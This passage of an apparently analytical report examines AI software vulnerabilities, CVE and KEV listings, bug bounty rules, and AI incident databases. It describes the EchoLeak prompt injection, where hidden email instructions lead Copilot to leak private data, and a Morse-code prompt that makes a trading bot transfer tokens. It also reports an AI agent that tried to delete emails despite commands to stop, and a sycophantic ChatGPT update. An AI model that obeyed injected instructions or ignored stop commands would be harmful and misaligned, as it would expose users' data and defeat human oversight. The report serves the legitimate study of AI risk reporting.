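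LiteLLM is also an attractive target because one installation can hold the keys to many AI services. eSecurity Planet reports that the security company Wiz saw sustained attacks on LiteLLM during 90 days of monitoring decoy systems. Some of the danger comes from outside LiteLLM's own code, so its developers cannot prevent it by improving their database queries. For example, Expel lists among the main risks a case in which someone put malicious code into Trivy, a separate security tool.

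### Why does the same product keep coming back?

Listing flaws one at a time could encourage narrow repairs, because an agency meets its deadline for CVE-2025-3248 by installing version 1.3.0, whatever that version leaves unfixed. But CISA lists a flaw only once it has a remedy, so the listing probably did not influence the developers' decision to require a login as the first repair. Most of the later repairs also came before the flaws were listed. Langflow's developers finished the repair for CVE-2026-55255 eleven weeks before its listing, and IBM released the repair for CVE-2026-9198 eighteen days before its listing. The public-flow flaw may be an exception, because version 1.9.0 came out after that flaw was listed.

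A listing could still affect what developers do next, but the first Langflow entry was disappointing in this respect. It drew attention to the code-checking function, and the Zero Day Initiative reported two more flaws there within three months. Almost six months later, the developers still had not provided a patch.

Closer scrutiny clearly played a part. The researcher who discovered the public-flow flaw found it by reading code that Langflow's developers had already fixed, according to the title of the original post, *CVE-2026-33017*. Such scrutiny is a benefit of publicity, although attackers can read the same code. It can explain why people found so many flaws in a short time, but not why the flaws were there.

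Weak original design is the best-supported explanation for that. Several of IBM's disclosures from July to October list affected versions starting at 1.0.0, which suggests that the weaknesses predate the first listing, though a cautious company might choose a wide range without testing every version. Expel attributes all six listed flaws to Langflow running code or flows without properly checking who was asking or what that person was allowed to run. It describes a similar pattern in Flowise, another tool for building agents by connecting boxes. Three of Flowise's riskiest flaws involve one feature, and the tool's default login protection was historically weak.

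Langflow's developers also seem to have been short of time, or at least slow to respond. The security company Tenable tried to contact them three times in January and February 2026 about another flaw, CVE-2026-5027, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Stack (2026) says they took six months to acknowledge the flaw and release a fix, but the fix was in version 1.9.0, so the wait for the patch itself was closer to three months.

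IBM is a large company, so a shortage of maintainers would reflect how many people it assigns to a free product. By the summer it was responding faster. It had reserved an identifier for CVE-2026-9198 by 21 May and released a patch eight weeks later. The flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported in July 2025 had gone unfixed for about nine months, until version 1.9.0, if that version did fix it. The improvement followed several listings, but also months of bad publicity and a stream of new reports.

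Langflow's maintainers do not appear to have explained publicly why they required a login instead of adding a sandbox. Their discussions from early 2025 would be the most direct evidence. If they put off a sandbox because customers wanted a quick patch, outside pressure contributed to the narrow repair. If nobody proposed one, poor design or lack of time is the more likely cause.

Other evidence could help to separate the explanations:

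- The code's history would show when each weakness entered the program. Many weaknesses introduced after May 2025 would count against the idea that researchers were only discovering old mistakes.
- The number of reports each month, compared with the number for a similar product that CISA had not listed, would show how much scrutiny the first entry attracted.
- Records of how many people worked on security, and how long each report waited, would test the shortage of maintainers.
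- A comparison of repairs made before and after a product's first listing would test whether listing encourages narrow patches. If 30% of repairs needed a second attempt both before and after, listing would be an unlikely cause.

Ordinary software also gets incomplete repairs. CISA listed two other flaws on the same day as CVE-2026-9198, and both involved faulty fixes. Attackers had bypassed the first fix for the flaw in N-able's N-central, a tool for managing computers remotely. The flaw in Apache Tomcat, a web server program, came from a patch for an earlier flaw, as SecurityWeek reports.

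### How much of the catalog concerns AI?

AI products are still a small part of the KEV catalog. No one seems to have published a count, but Langflow has six entries and LiteLLM has three, which makes at least nine, or about 0.5% of the 1,814 entries in early December 2026. D-Link, which makes home routers, had 26 by May.

The total depends partly on what counts as an AI product. On 2 September CISA also added flaws in Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks, and Starlette, a general toolkit for building web services. eSecurity Planet treats both as part of the infrastructure that AI systems use, but people also use them for work unrelated to AI.

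Expel looked at a much larger group of more than 1,250 flaws in products from 50 AI suppliers, and estimated that 4.2% of them, or about 53, showed evidence of exploitation. That percentage is close to CISA's 2021 estimate of under 4% for all known flaws, but Expel's evidence includes published attack code and high EPSS scores, neither of which CISA would count as exploitation.

The estimate may also miss some real attacks. Expel gives figures for ten products, and nine of them have exactly three flaws with evidence of exploitation, which looks more like a shortlist than a full count. Langflow has six. The ten products' total is 33 out of 770 flaws, or 4.3%, so the overall estimate may rest largely on these shortlists. Expel's six Langflow flaws are the six that CISA has listed, and they do not include CVE-2026-5027, which attackers were already using in June.

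## Which failures of AI models count as flaws to be fixed?

The listed flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM are mistakes in ordinary code, which any web service might contain. An AI model can also do harm while the code around it works as its developers intended. A chatbot may invent the dose of a medicine, or obey instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. If such behaviour counts as a vulnerability, it can get a CVE identifier and might enter the KEV catalog. Otherwise, the developer's own rules determine whether anyone has to look at it.

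### Why CVE identifiers fit models poorly

A CVE record usually names a product and the versions that contain the flaw. The first Langflow entry covered versions before 1.3.0, so administrators could check whether their server was affected. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability also requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, which roughly means someone can read, alter or block something without permission.

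A model's behaviour is harder to establish, because the same question can get a different answer each time. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that models have no clear line between an exploited state and an unexploited one. If a harmful answer appears in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. Even 100 clean attempts after a fix don't prove that it worked, because an unchanged model would pass them all 13% of the time.

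Users also expect models to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email hardly needs a repair, and Cattell and colleagues think that even thousands of missed emails might only call for a small update to the training data. A reliable method of getting any email past the filter is more serious, and a developer may consider some other outputs unacceptable even once. Someone has to judge each case, whereas a bug that lets a stranger run code on a server is clearly a flaw, even if it happens only once.

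Version numbers are often missing too. Most people use models on a company's servers, where the company can change a model without telling them. Outsiders can then no longer reproduce the failure, so they can't check whether the company fixed it or how. The company may not know what to fix either. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI failures, developers said they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

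To repair a flaw, a developer might have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow the purposes for which it offers the model, none of which gives an administrator a patch to install before a deadline.

### EchoLeak

A failure that involves a model can still get an identifier. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and files. An attacker could send the worker an email with hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and pass private data to the attacker, without the worker clicking on anything. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is a form of prompt injection.

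EchoLeak fits the CVE definition because private data could leave a product without permission, whatever happened inside the model. The identifier also refers to a product that customers recognise. But Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install. A KEV deadline for this kind of flaw would give agencies nothing to do once the developer had fixed it.

### Should models have identifiers of their own?

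The clearest argument against treating a model's failures as flaws in the model is *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chip maker NVIDIA. The company compares a model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's commands to its database and the database runs them, the flaw is in the website. Likewise, a model that responds to a malicious prompt is working normally, and the fault lies with the application that let the prompt through or failed to check the result.

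NVIDIA would apply two tests to any proposed identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that broke security, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Most attacks fail the second test because they work on nearly all models. NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. Users can identify and replace the corrupted model because it is a particular file.

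An early case, CVE-2019-20634, supports this view. It concerned an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. An attacker who saw how the filter scored enough emails could build a copy of its model. Cattell and colleagues describe CVE-2019-20634 as the first identifier for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. The remedy involved limiting the information the system gave out, which is a change to the application.

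That answer depends on the application being able to stop the attack. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, argues that defences for large models are hard to evaluate and that attackers often find inputs the defences don't cover. A small company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can add a filter, but it can't retrain the model. If the filter fails, the same attack may work on every other product that uses the model. Only the model's developer can fix the common cause, but no identifier is assigned to it.

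NVIDIA's approach also leaves out people harmed by a model that no one has attacked. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an auditor certified as unbiased but that is biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know about the bias, and the developer has a flaw to fix.

Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a separate process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They use "flaw" more broadly than security specialists do, to mean any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and scope, which the developer sets out in a published document. Anyone who reports a failure has to show, partly through automated checks, that the model departs from this document often enough to be statistically convincing. If the developer disagrees, an independent panel decides.

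Because the developer writes the document, a company could state that its chatbot is not for medical advice, and every wrong dose would fall outside its scope. Cattell and colleagues would therefore widen the scope to include common uses that the developer did not plan for. The panel would then have to decide how common a use must be to be included. Organisers tried the process at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference, and Longpre and colleagues consider it feasible based on that trial. But a conference trial can't show whether a company would accept a ruling that required expensive changes to its main product.

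Bieringer and colleagues are more pessimistic about borrowing from existing systems, which they call "doomed to fail". The OECD's reporting format has 29 fields on matters such as who suffered harm, but none on the attacker or the weakness the attacker used. CVE records do catalogue weaknesses, but researchers already know that almost every AI model has much the same ones.

NVIDIA starts from the same fact and concludes that identifiers for models would be useless. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that reports should record which weaknesses attackers exploit. A developer can't test a model against every possible input, so evidence of the inputs that attackers use would help it choose which ones to test. The KEV catalog is based on similar reasoning, which makes a registry of exploited AI failures look more useful than a list of everything that could go wrong with a model.

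Their proposals are practical. Companies could share harmful inputs in batches, which would give developers time to prepare. To protect trade secrets, a company could demonstrate the cause of a failure on a public model instead of revealing its own. But they admit that proving the cause may be impossible, in which case a registry might record what the attacker typed but not what needs to be repaired.

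The existing process could handle failures like EchoLeak, so "doomed to fail" is too strong for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. On that view, many security failures of AI products need no new system. The case for a new system is much stronger when one attack works on many companies' models, or when a failure involves no attacker.

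### FLARE-AI and the problem of where to report

Someone who discovers an AI failure currently has to work out which of these definitions each organisation uses. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, of which between 4 and about 20 were compulsory. CISA's had the most compulsory fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know some of the channels existed, and the study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might fail in the same way.

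Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CISA. People who report failures wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI, the system the team built, tries to satisfy both with six compulsory fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts any kind of AI failure and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

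- Has the failure already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If a person answers "yes" to the last question, the normal process stops and they see guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. For example, a person who says that an attacker could use the failure gets questions about attackers.

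FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a machine-readable report. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests sending it to the model's developer and to relevant security bodies and incident databases. The person can send the report to any of them in one step, or download it without sending it. Several of these organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.

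This should save work for people who report failures, although Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It also doesn't oblige a developer to accept a report as valid. Answering "yes" to both opening questions doesn't show that anyone exploited a failure, because a chatbot might have hurt someone by accident and also be open to abuse that nobody has tried. An official registry limited to exploited failures would need evidence that an attacker caused the harm.

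### What developers pay for

Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, are some of the most public evidence of how developers decide which flaws matter. The evidence is incomplete because developers also fix problems that their own testers find, and a company may work hard on a type of failure for which it pays outsiders nothing. But a bounty's rules influence where researchers look and determine which reports the company's security staff have to check.

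An important question is whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) count as flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems alongside its existing one for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic stated its position in a May 2026 bounty policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describe Google's rules at launch. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, covers Copilot for personal accounts.

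| Developer | Can earn a reward | Normally earns nothing | Channel for unpaid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacking another person's AI agent; leaks of OpenAI's secrets; getting round account bans | Jailbreaks; other breaches of content rules without demonstrable harm | Form for reporting content |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks; harmful content; hallucinations | Email address |
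| Google | Unauthorised actions; data theft; enabling phishing; model theft | Jailbreaks; hallucinations; copyright and alignment problems | Feedback tool in the product |
| Microsoft | Stealing another user's data or acting in that user's name; extracting private training data | Harmful or biased content; prompt injection that affects only the attacker; leaks of Copilot's hidden instructions | Security portal, under "AI derived harm" |

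All four companies pay for reports of failures that let an attacker get at another person's data or account, and direct most complaints about a model's output to other channels. This division is close to the CVE definition, though no law requires the companies to use that definition.

Some rewards are also higher for traditional flaws. Microsoft normally pays up to $30,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker insert code into Copilot, but no more than $8,000 for one that manipulates the model's response. Google's base reward is up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. But of the 13 companies that Piao and colleagues found with separate prices for AI failures, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity.

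OpenAI has an unusually exact condition for cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent. The attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This makes reports easy to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 23% for an attack that works 5% of the time.

An attack that rarely works can still do more harm than one that usually works, if it reaches enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack works 60% of the time and reaches 1,000 people, while another works 5% of the time and reaches 100,000 by email. The first harms 600 people and the second 5,000. If each victim loses the same amount, the second attack does more than eight times as much harm but falls below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI may still reward other failures case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have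 a specific remedy, so the threshold need not exclude every such attack.

The same preferences appear across the industry. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. More than a third of the companies had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Where policies took a position on a type of failure, the results were lopsided:

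| Type of failure | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a company whose policy doesn't mention a type of failure may still treat it as a flaw. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

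Developers do pay for some jailbreaks. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against biological weapons. The programme is private, and participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. A year earlier, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). These rewards are several times the maximum for hijacking an agent under OpenAI's public safety bounty. They show that developers can define, verify and pay for a failure in a model's behaviour when they consider the possible harm serious enough.

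### Why developers decline to treat some behaviour as a flaw

Companies give fairly similar reasons for excluding AI failures. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, the most common were that a report showed too little impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies said that testers could not reproduce the failure reliably, and only two said that they could not patch it.

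Piao and colleagues report that Google declined to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities for two of these reasons: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and complete prevention might be impossible. The first reason makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing. It is less convincing when the person uses the answer to defraud somebody outside the session. It also fails when a user persuades a chatbot to discuss methods of suicide and then comes to harm. Under symmetric user risk, the harm to the fraud victim and the harm to the user both count in full.

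The second reason is better, but a developer that can't prevent every jailbreak may still be able to make them rarer or harder to carry out. Google may well agree, because although it objected to handling jailbreaks as security flaws, it asked people to keep reporting them through its products.

Anthropic has declined to treat a behaviour of Claude Code, its programming tool, as a vulnerability for a different reason. Users can turn on a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking each time. It can then change any file in its working folder, and other software on the computer may run the changed files. Anthropic considers the user who turned the mode on responsible for this.

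There is a reasonable case for that, because the user chose speed over checking and a repair that restored the checks would remove the feature. But the argument is only as strong as the user's understanding of that choice. Someone who expects Claude Code to edit text may not realise that an edit can lead another program to run harmful code. A clearer warning might prevent much of the harm with little downside, and Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk.

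Anthropic took a different approach to flaws that let Claude Code run commands without the user's permission. It was working on a repair it expected to be more complete, and warned that it would probably treat new reports as duplicates if that repair would fix the flaws they described. This is closer to removing a cause than Langflow's first fix was. The approach also means researchers earn less for finding further examples, which could leave Anthropic with less evidence on whether the repair covers them all.

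Both positions are general rules, but Piao and colleagues also mention a case involving a specific report. Researchers told several companies that invisible characters could mislead their language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not introduce a fix at the time. A company that has no category for a report can overlook its security value, even when that value is plain to the person who sent it.

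### Whose harms come first

These rules best protect people whose data or accounts an attacker could reach through an AI product. Microsoft gives its highest rating, "Critical", to prompt injections that steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, including attacks like EchoLeak. A worker whose assistant can read company email and files has more to gain from this protection than someone who asks a free chatbot for advice, because the assistant has more data to leak.

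Harm to the developer's own property also gets a high severity rating. Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as "Critical" but reconstructing confidential records from training data as "Important", one level lower, although the records might contain many people's private details. Under symmetric user risk, the comparison should depend on how many people the leak exposes and what happens to them, and the loss of a model would matter to users mainly through its later effects on them.

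People harmed by a model's output, either as its readers or as its subjects, get less protection. Microsoft accepts reports of content that encourages self-harm or treats groups unfairly, but gives them no severity rating, and its Copilot bounty doesn't pay for them. Its category for false information covers content created to deceive. A model's mistake about a medicine, with no sign of intent to deceive, does not clearly belong in any category, although Microsoft says its list is incomplete.

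Piao and colleagues matched AI companies to 320 incidents in a public database and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of them. Only 5% of the companies accepted such problems as reportable flaws. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably contains too many cases of misinformation and too few unpublicized data thefts. It also counts all incidents equally, though one account takeover may do more damage than a hundred offensive answers. The figures are therefore good evidence that bounty rules cover different failures from the ones the public hears about, but weaker evidence that developers have their priorities wrong.

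Any loss from an official registry depends on what other work it would displace. Users could lose protection that developers already value highly if fixing a listed failure took staff away from an attack like EchoLeak, but they would probably lose much less if those staff would otherwise have been guarding the company's model against copying. A registry could also help people whom the present rules serve poorly, such as victims of fraud that a jailbroken chatbot made easier. It would do little for someone who followed a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, because no attacker was involved, and such cases already get the lowest priority under the bounty rules.

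## What do AI incident databases record, and do developers respond?

AI incident databases record many harms that bug bounty rules exclude, such as harm from a chatbot's mistaken medical advice. But the databases set no deadlines for fixes, and there is little evidence that an entry leads a developer to fix anything. When developers have fixed problems quickly after public harm, the pressure seems to have come from users, governments and lawsuits.

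### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is public and draws mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit a report, and a human editor decides whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They do not investigate whether each allegation is true.

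A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the injury. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A chatbot's false answer counts only if it has a consequence, such as a person relying on it. Editors classify a weakness that has not yet caused harm as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) compares the distinction between issues and incidents to the one in computer security between vulnerabilities and security incidents.

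The editors attach all newspaper articles about the same event to one incident, and add any later lawsuit or official investigation to the same record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. The numbering reached at least 1,783 later in the year, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page. The actual number of incidents is probably slightly lower, because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

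The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor almost automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.

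To find duplicates, software selects the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026. Mengesha and colleagues had counted 14,530 in the spring, including 5,312 hazards. Anyone can read the entries, but users can download only 100 at a time.

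The automatic labels can be broad. In November the monitor classified a Microsoft outage as an AI incident because the company's AI assistant was among the services that failed, although Microsoft denied that AI caused it. The AIID's editors would probably have rejected the outage, since they require AI to have helped cause the harm. The monitor also listed a military robot start-up's financial troubles as a hazard.

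MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE programme, runs a more private system. MITRE (2024) describes it as a way for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised data about attacks and other incidents involving AI systems. An entry can describe the affected AI components and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Anyone can submit an entry, but only the trusted contributors receive the data.

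MITRE does not appear to publish the number of entries. Its wider project on attacks against AI was still growing in May 2026 (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Companies may share reports with a confidential exchange that they would never give a journalist, but outsiders can't check what the exchange contains or whether any developer acted on it.

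### The Grok images in two databases

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's xAI, posted the altered pictures publicly. Between 29 December and 9 January, it generated around 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent, including 23,000 that probably showed children, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026).

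The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record for all of this, *Incident 1329*. It gives the date as 25 December 2025, and the database's *X (Twitter) users* page shows 29 reports attached to the record.

The OECD's monitor has at least eleven entries on Grok's sexualized images, dated from 2 January to 3 February 2026. Two are dated 2 January: *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026) and *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Sexually Abusive and Offensive Content, Prompting Public Outcry* (2026). *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) is nearly identical to another entry that has the same date and the same figure of 3 million images. Other entries cover new developments, such as a country blocking Grok. The AIID's editors would normally add these to the original incident.

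Neither count, one or eleven, measures the size of the harm. A single AIID incident number can cover 3 million images or a graduation ceremony at which an AI system skipped and misread students' names. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the ceremony as Incident 1503.

### Why a count is not a rate

To calculate a rate of harm, a researcher needs to know how much harm occurred and how often the system was used. The databases record only some of the harm, and the number of uses is usually unknown because companies rarely publish how many people use a system or what they use it for. If harmful events double while use triples, the system has become safer per use even though more people are getting hurt.

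Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters in a study of US users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to the estimated number of US chatbot users, then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

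| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

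Database entries rose at least sixfold while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The 77 OECD entries for 2025 covered only three individual cases. The rest were duplicates or articles about the problem in general.

The estimates are rough, because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI's test results also come from difficult conversations, so the share of harmful responses in ordinary ones was probably lower. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty, use rose while harm per conversation fell in 59% of runs. Harm per conversation rose in 10%, and the trend was unclear in 32%.

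The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share adjusts for the press's growing interest in AI but not for the growing use of AI. Press interest also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are getting a larger share of coverage and others a smaller one.

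### Who gets recorded

Before an event enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to find and accept the report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these six steps multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shocking chatbot reply has an 80% chance of passing each step and an unfair credit decision has a 50% chance. About 26% of the chatbot replies would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the credit decisions. If both happened equally often, the chatbot replies would look about 17 times as common.

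*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounted for 46.9% of the entries in AIAAIC, another public collection, compared with 6.5% for the United Kingdom and 5.9% for China. In the AIID, Tesla and Facebook had each deployed the AI system in about 6% of incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of the AIID's incidents, and that almost all the reports came from English-language media.

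These shares do not show how much of the pattern is bias. Many AI companies are American, and products with more users have more chances to harm someone. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies told US investors about such risks, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI's fame and the number of people who use ChatGPT could both explain that. Separating the two would require a count of harms that does not depend on the press, and no such count exists for most kinds of harm.

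A few people's choices also affect what the AIID contains. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people, accounts for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Atherton, who edits the database, had seen reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and searched back through the local news. This filled a gap in the record, but Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

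Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents from three databases, all involving children. Every account came from someone other than a child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a person bringing a lawsuit. The study probably undercounts growing dependence on a chatbot, because such dependence rarely produces a single event that a newspaper or court would notice.

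The biases can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine. According to the same analysis, the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the databases are missing a growing share of incidents.

### Accidents and exploited failures

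The databases separate attacks from accidents only loosely. Atherton and McGregor distinguish between misuse, failure and security incidents, but an event can fit more than one description. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts AIID entries by cause and follows trends in intentional misuse, but a person can misuse AI without exploiting a failure. For example, a fraudster may clone someone's voice with a tool that works exactly as its developer designed it.

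No published study seems to have measured the share of entries in which someone exploited an AI failure. Atherton's grouping of the 148 incidents from May to July gives a rough idea. Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual abuse make up 64 of them (43%), and most of these involve deliberate misuse. The group for AI agents and cybersecurity, where attacks on AI systems themselves would mostly appear, has only 11 (7%).

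Even those 11 include accidents as well as attacks. In one accident, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite commands to stop. In one attack, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. An official registry of exploited AI failures could therefore cover a few percent of the AIID's incidents or nearly half of them, depending on whether it included harm done with tools that worked as intended. The Grok images would probably qualify either way, because users asked for them deliberately and Grok's safeguards failed.

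Attacks are also harder to track than accidents, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attempts rarely reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Do developers respond to entries?

Richards and colleagues appear to have made the only direct study of how developers respond. They analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in March 2025 and 4,743 attached reports. Since 2023, the AIID's editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses, meaning public acknowledgements by the organisations allegedly responsible, but only five met that definition. The others mostly described what victims, schools or legislators had done, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist.

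One of the five was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another was Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini chatbot. The companies promised to improve but gave little detail about what they would change. No developer appeared to have sent its response directly to the database.

Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month of one incident that affected an organisation, whereas Tay's users got only the blog post. This pattern would conflict with symmetric user risk, under which the victim's status should make no difference, but two incidents are weak evidence of a general habit.

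The study is good evidence that developers do not use the AIID to explain their failures, but much weaker evidence that they ignore the entries, because a developer could read one and change its product without saying so. To detect whether entries lead to repairs, a researcher would have to compare the date of each entry with the date of the repair and account for everything else that happened in between, which nobody seems to have done.

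The AIID's current rules make its response label even less useful for learning whether developers fixed a problem. Atherton and McGregor define a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a regulator's inquiry or a lawsuit. The AIID marks the Grok incident "Responded", but readers can't tell from that label whether xAI repaired anything.

### Three repairs after public harm

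On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, praising even bad or dangerous ideas. Users posted examples, the press reported them, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its tests, and that it had released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

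OpenAI most likely withdrew the new version because users complained and the press publicized their complaints. Courts and regulators had no time to act, and any database entry would have relied on the same complaints and press coverage. The fix was also unusually easy because OpenAI still had the older version.

X was slower to limit Grok. On 2 January 2026, French prosecutors promised an investigation, and India's IT ministry reportedly gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about obscene content, according to Futurism. Musk's first comment, the same day, was a laughing emoji. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Gizmodo asked for comment.

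By 6 January, Grok's sexualized images had drawn a backlash from governments worldwide, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers. Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked Grok, and it faced an investigation in the United Kingdom, according to OECD's *AI Tool Grok Blocked and Investigated for Generating Illegal and Harmful Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

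Governments probably influenced X more than the press did. The companies had dismissed journalists' questions, but some countries lifted their bans after X introduced new safety measures, so it had a direct reason to introduce them. Press coverage also helped bring the images to governments' attention. The OECD's first entries date from 2 January, but its software took them from news that was already public.

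In early February, Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent after the repair, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

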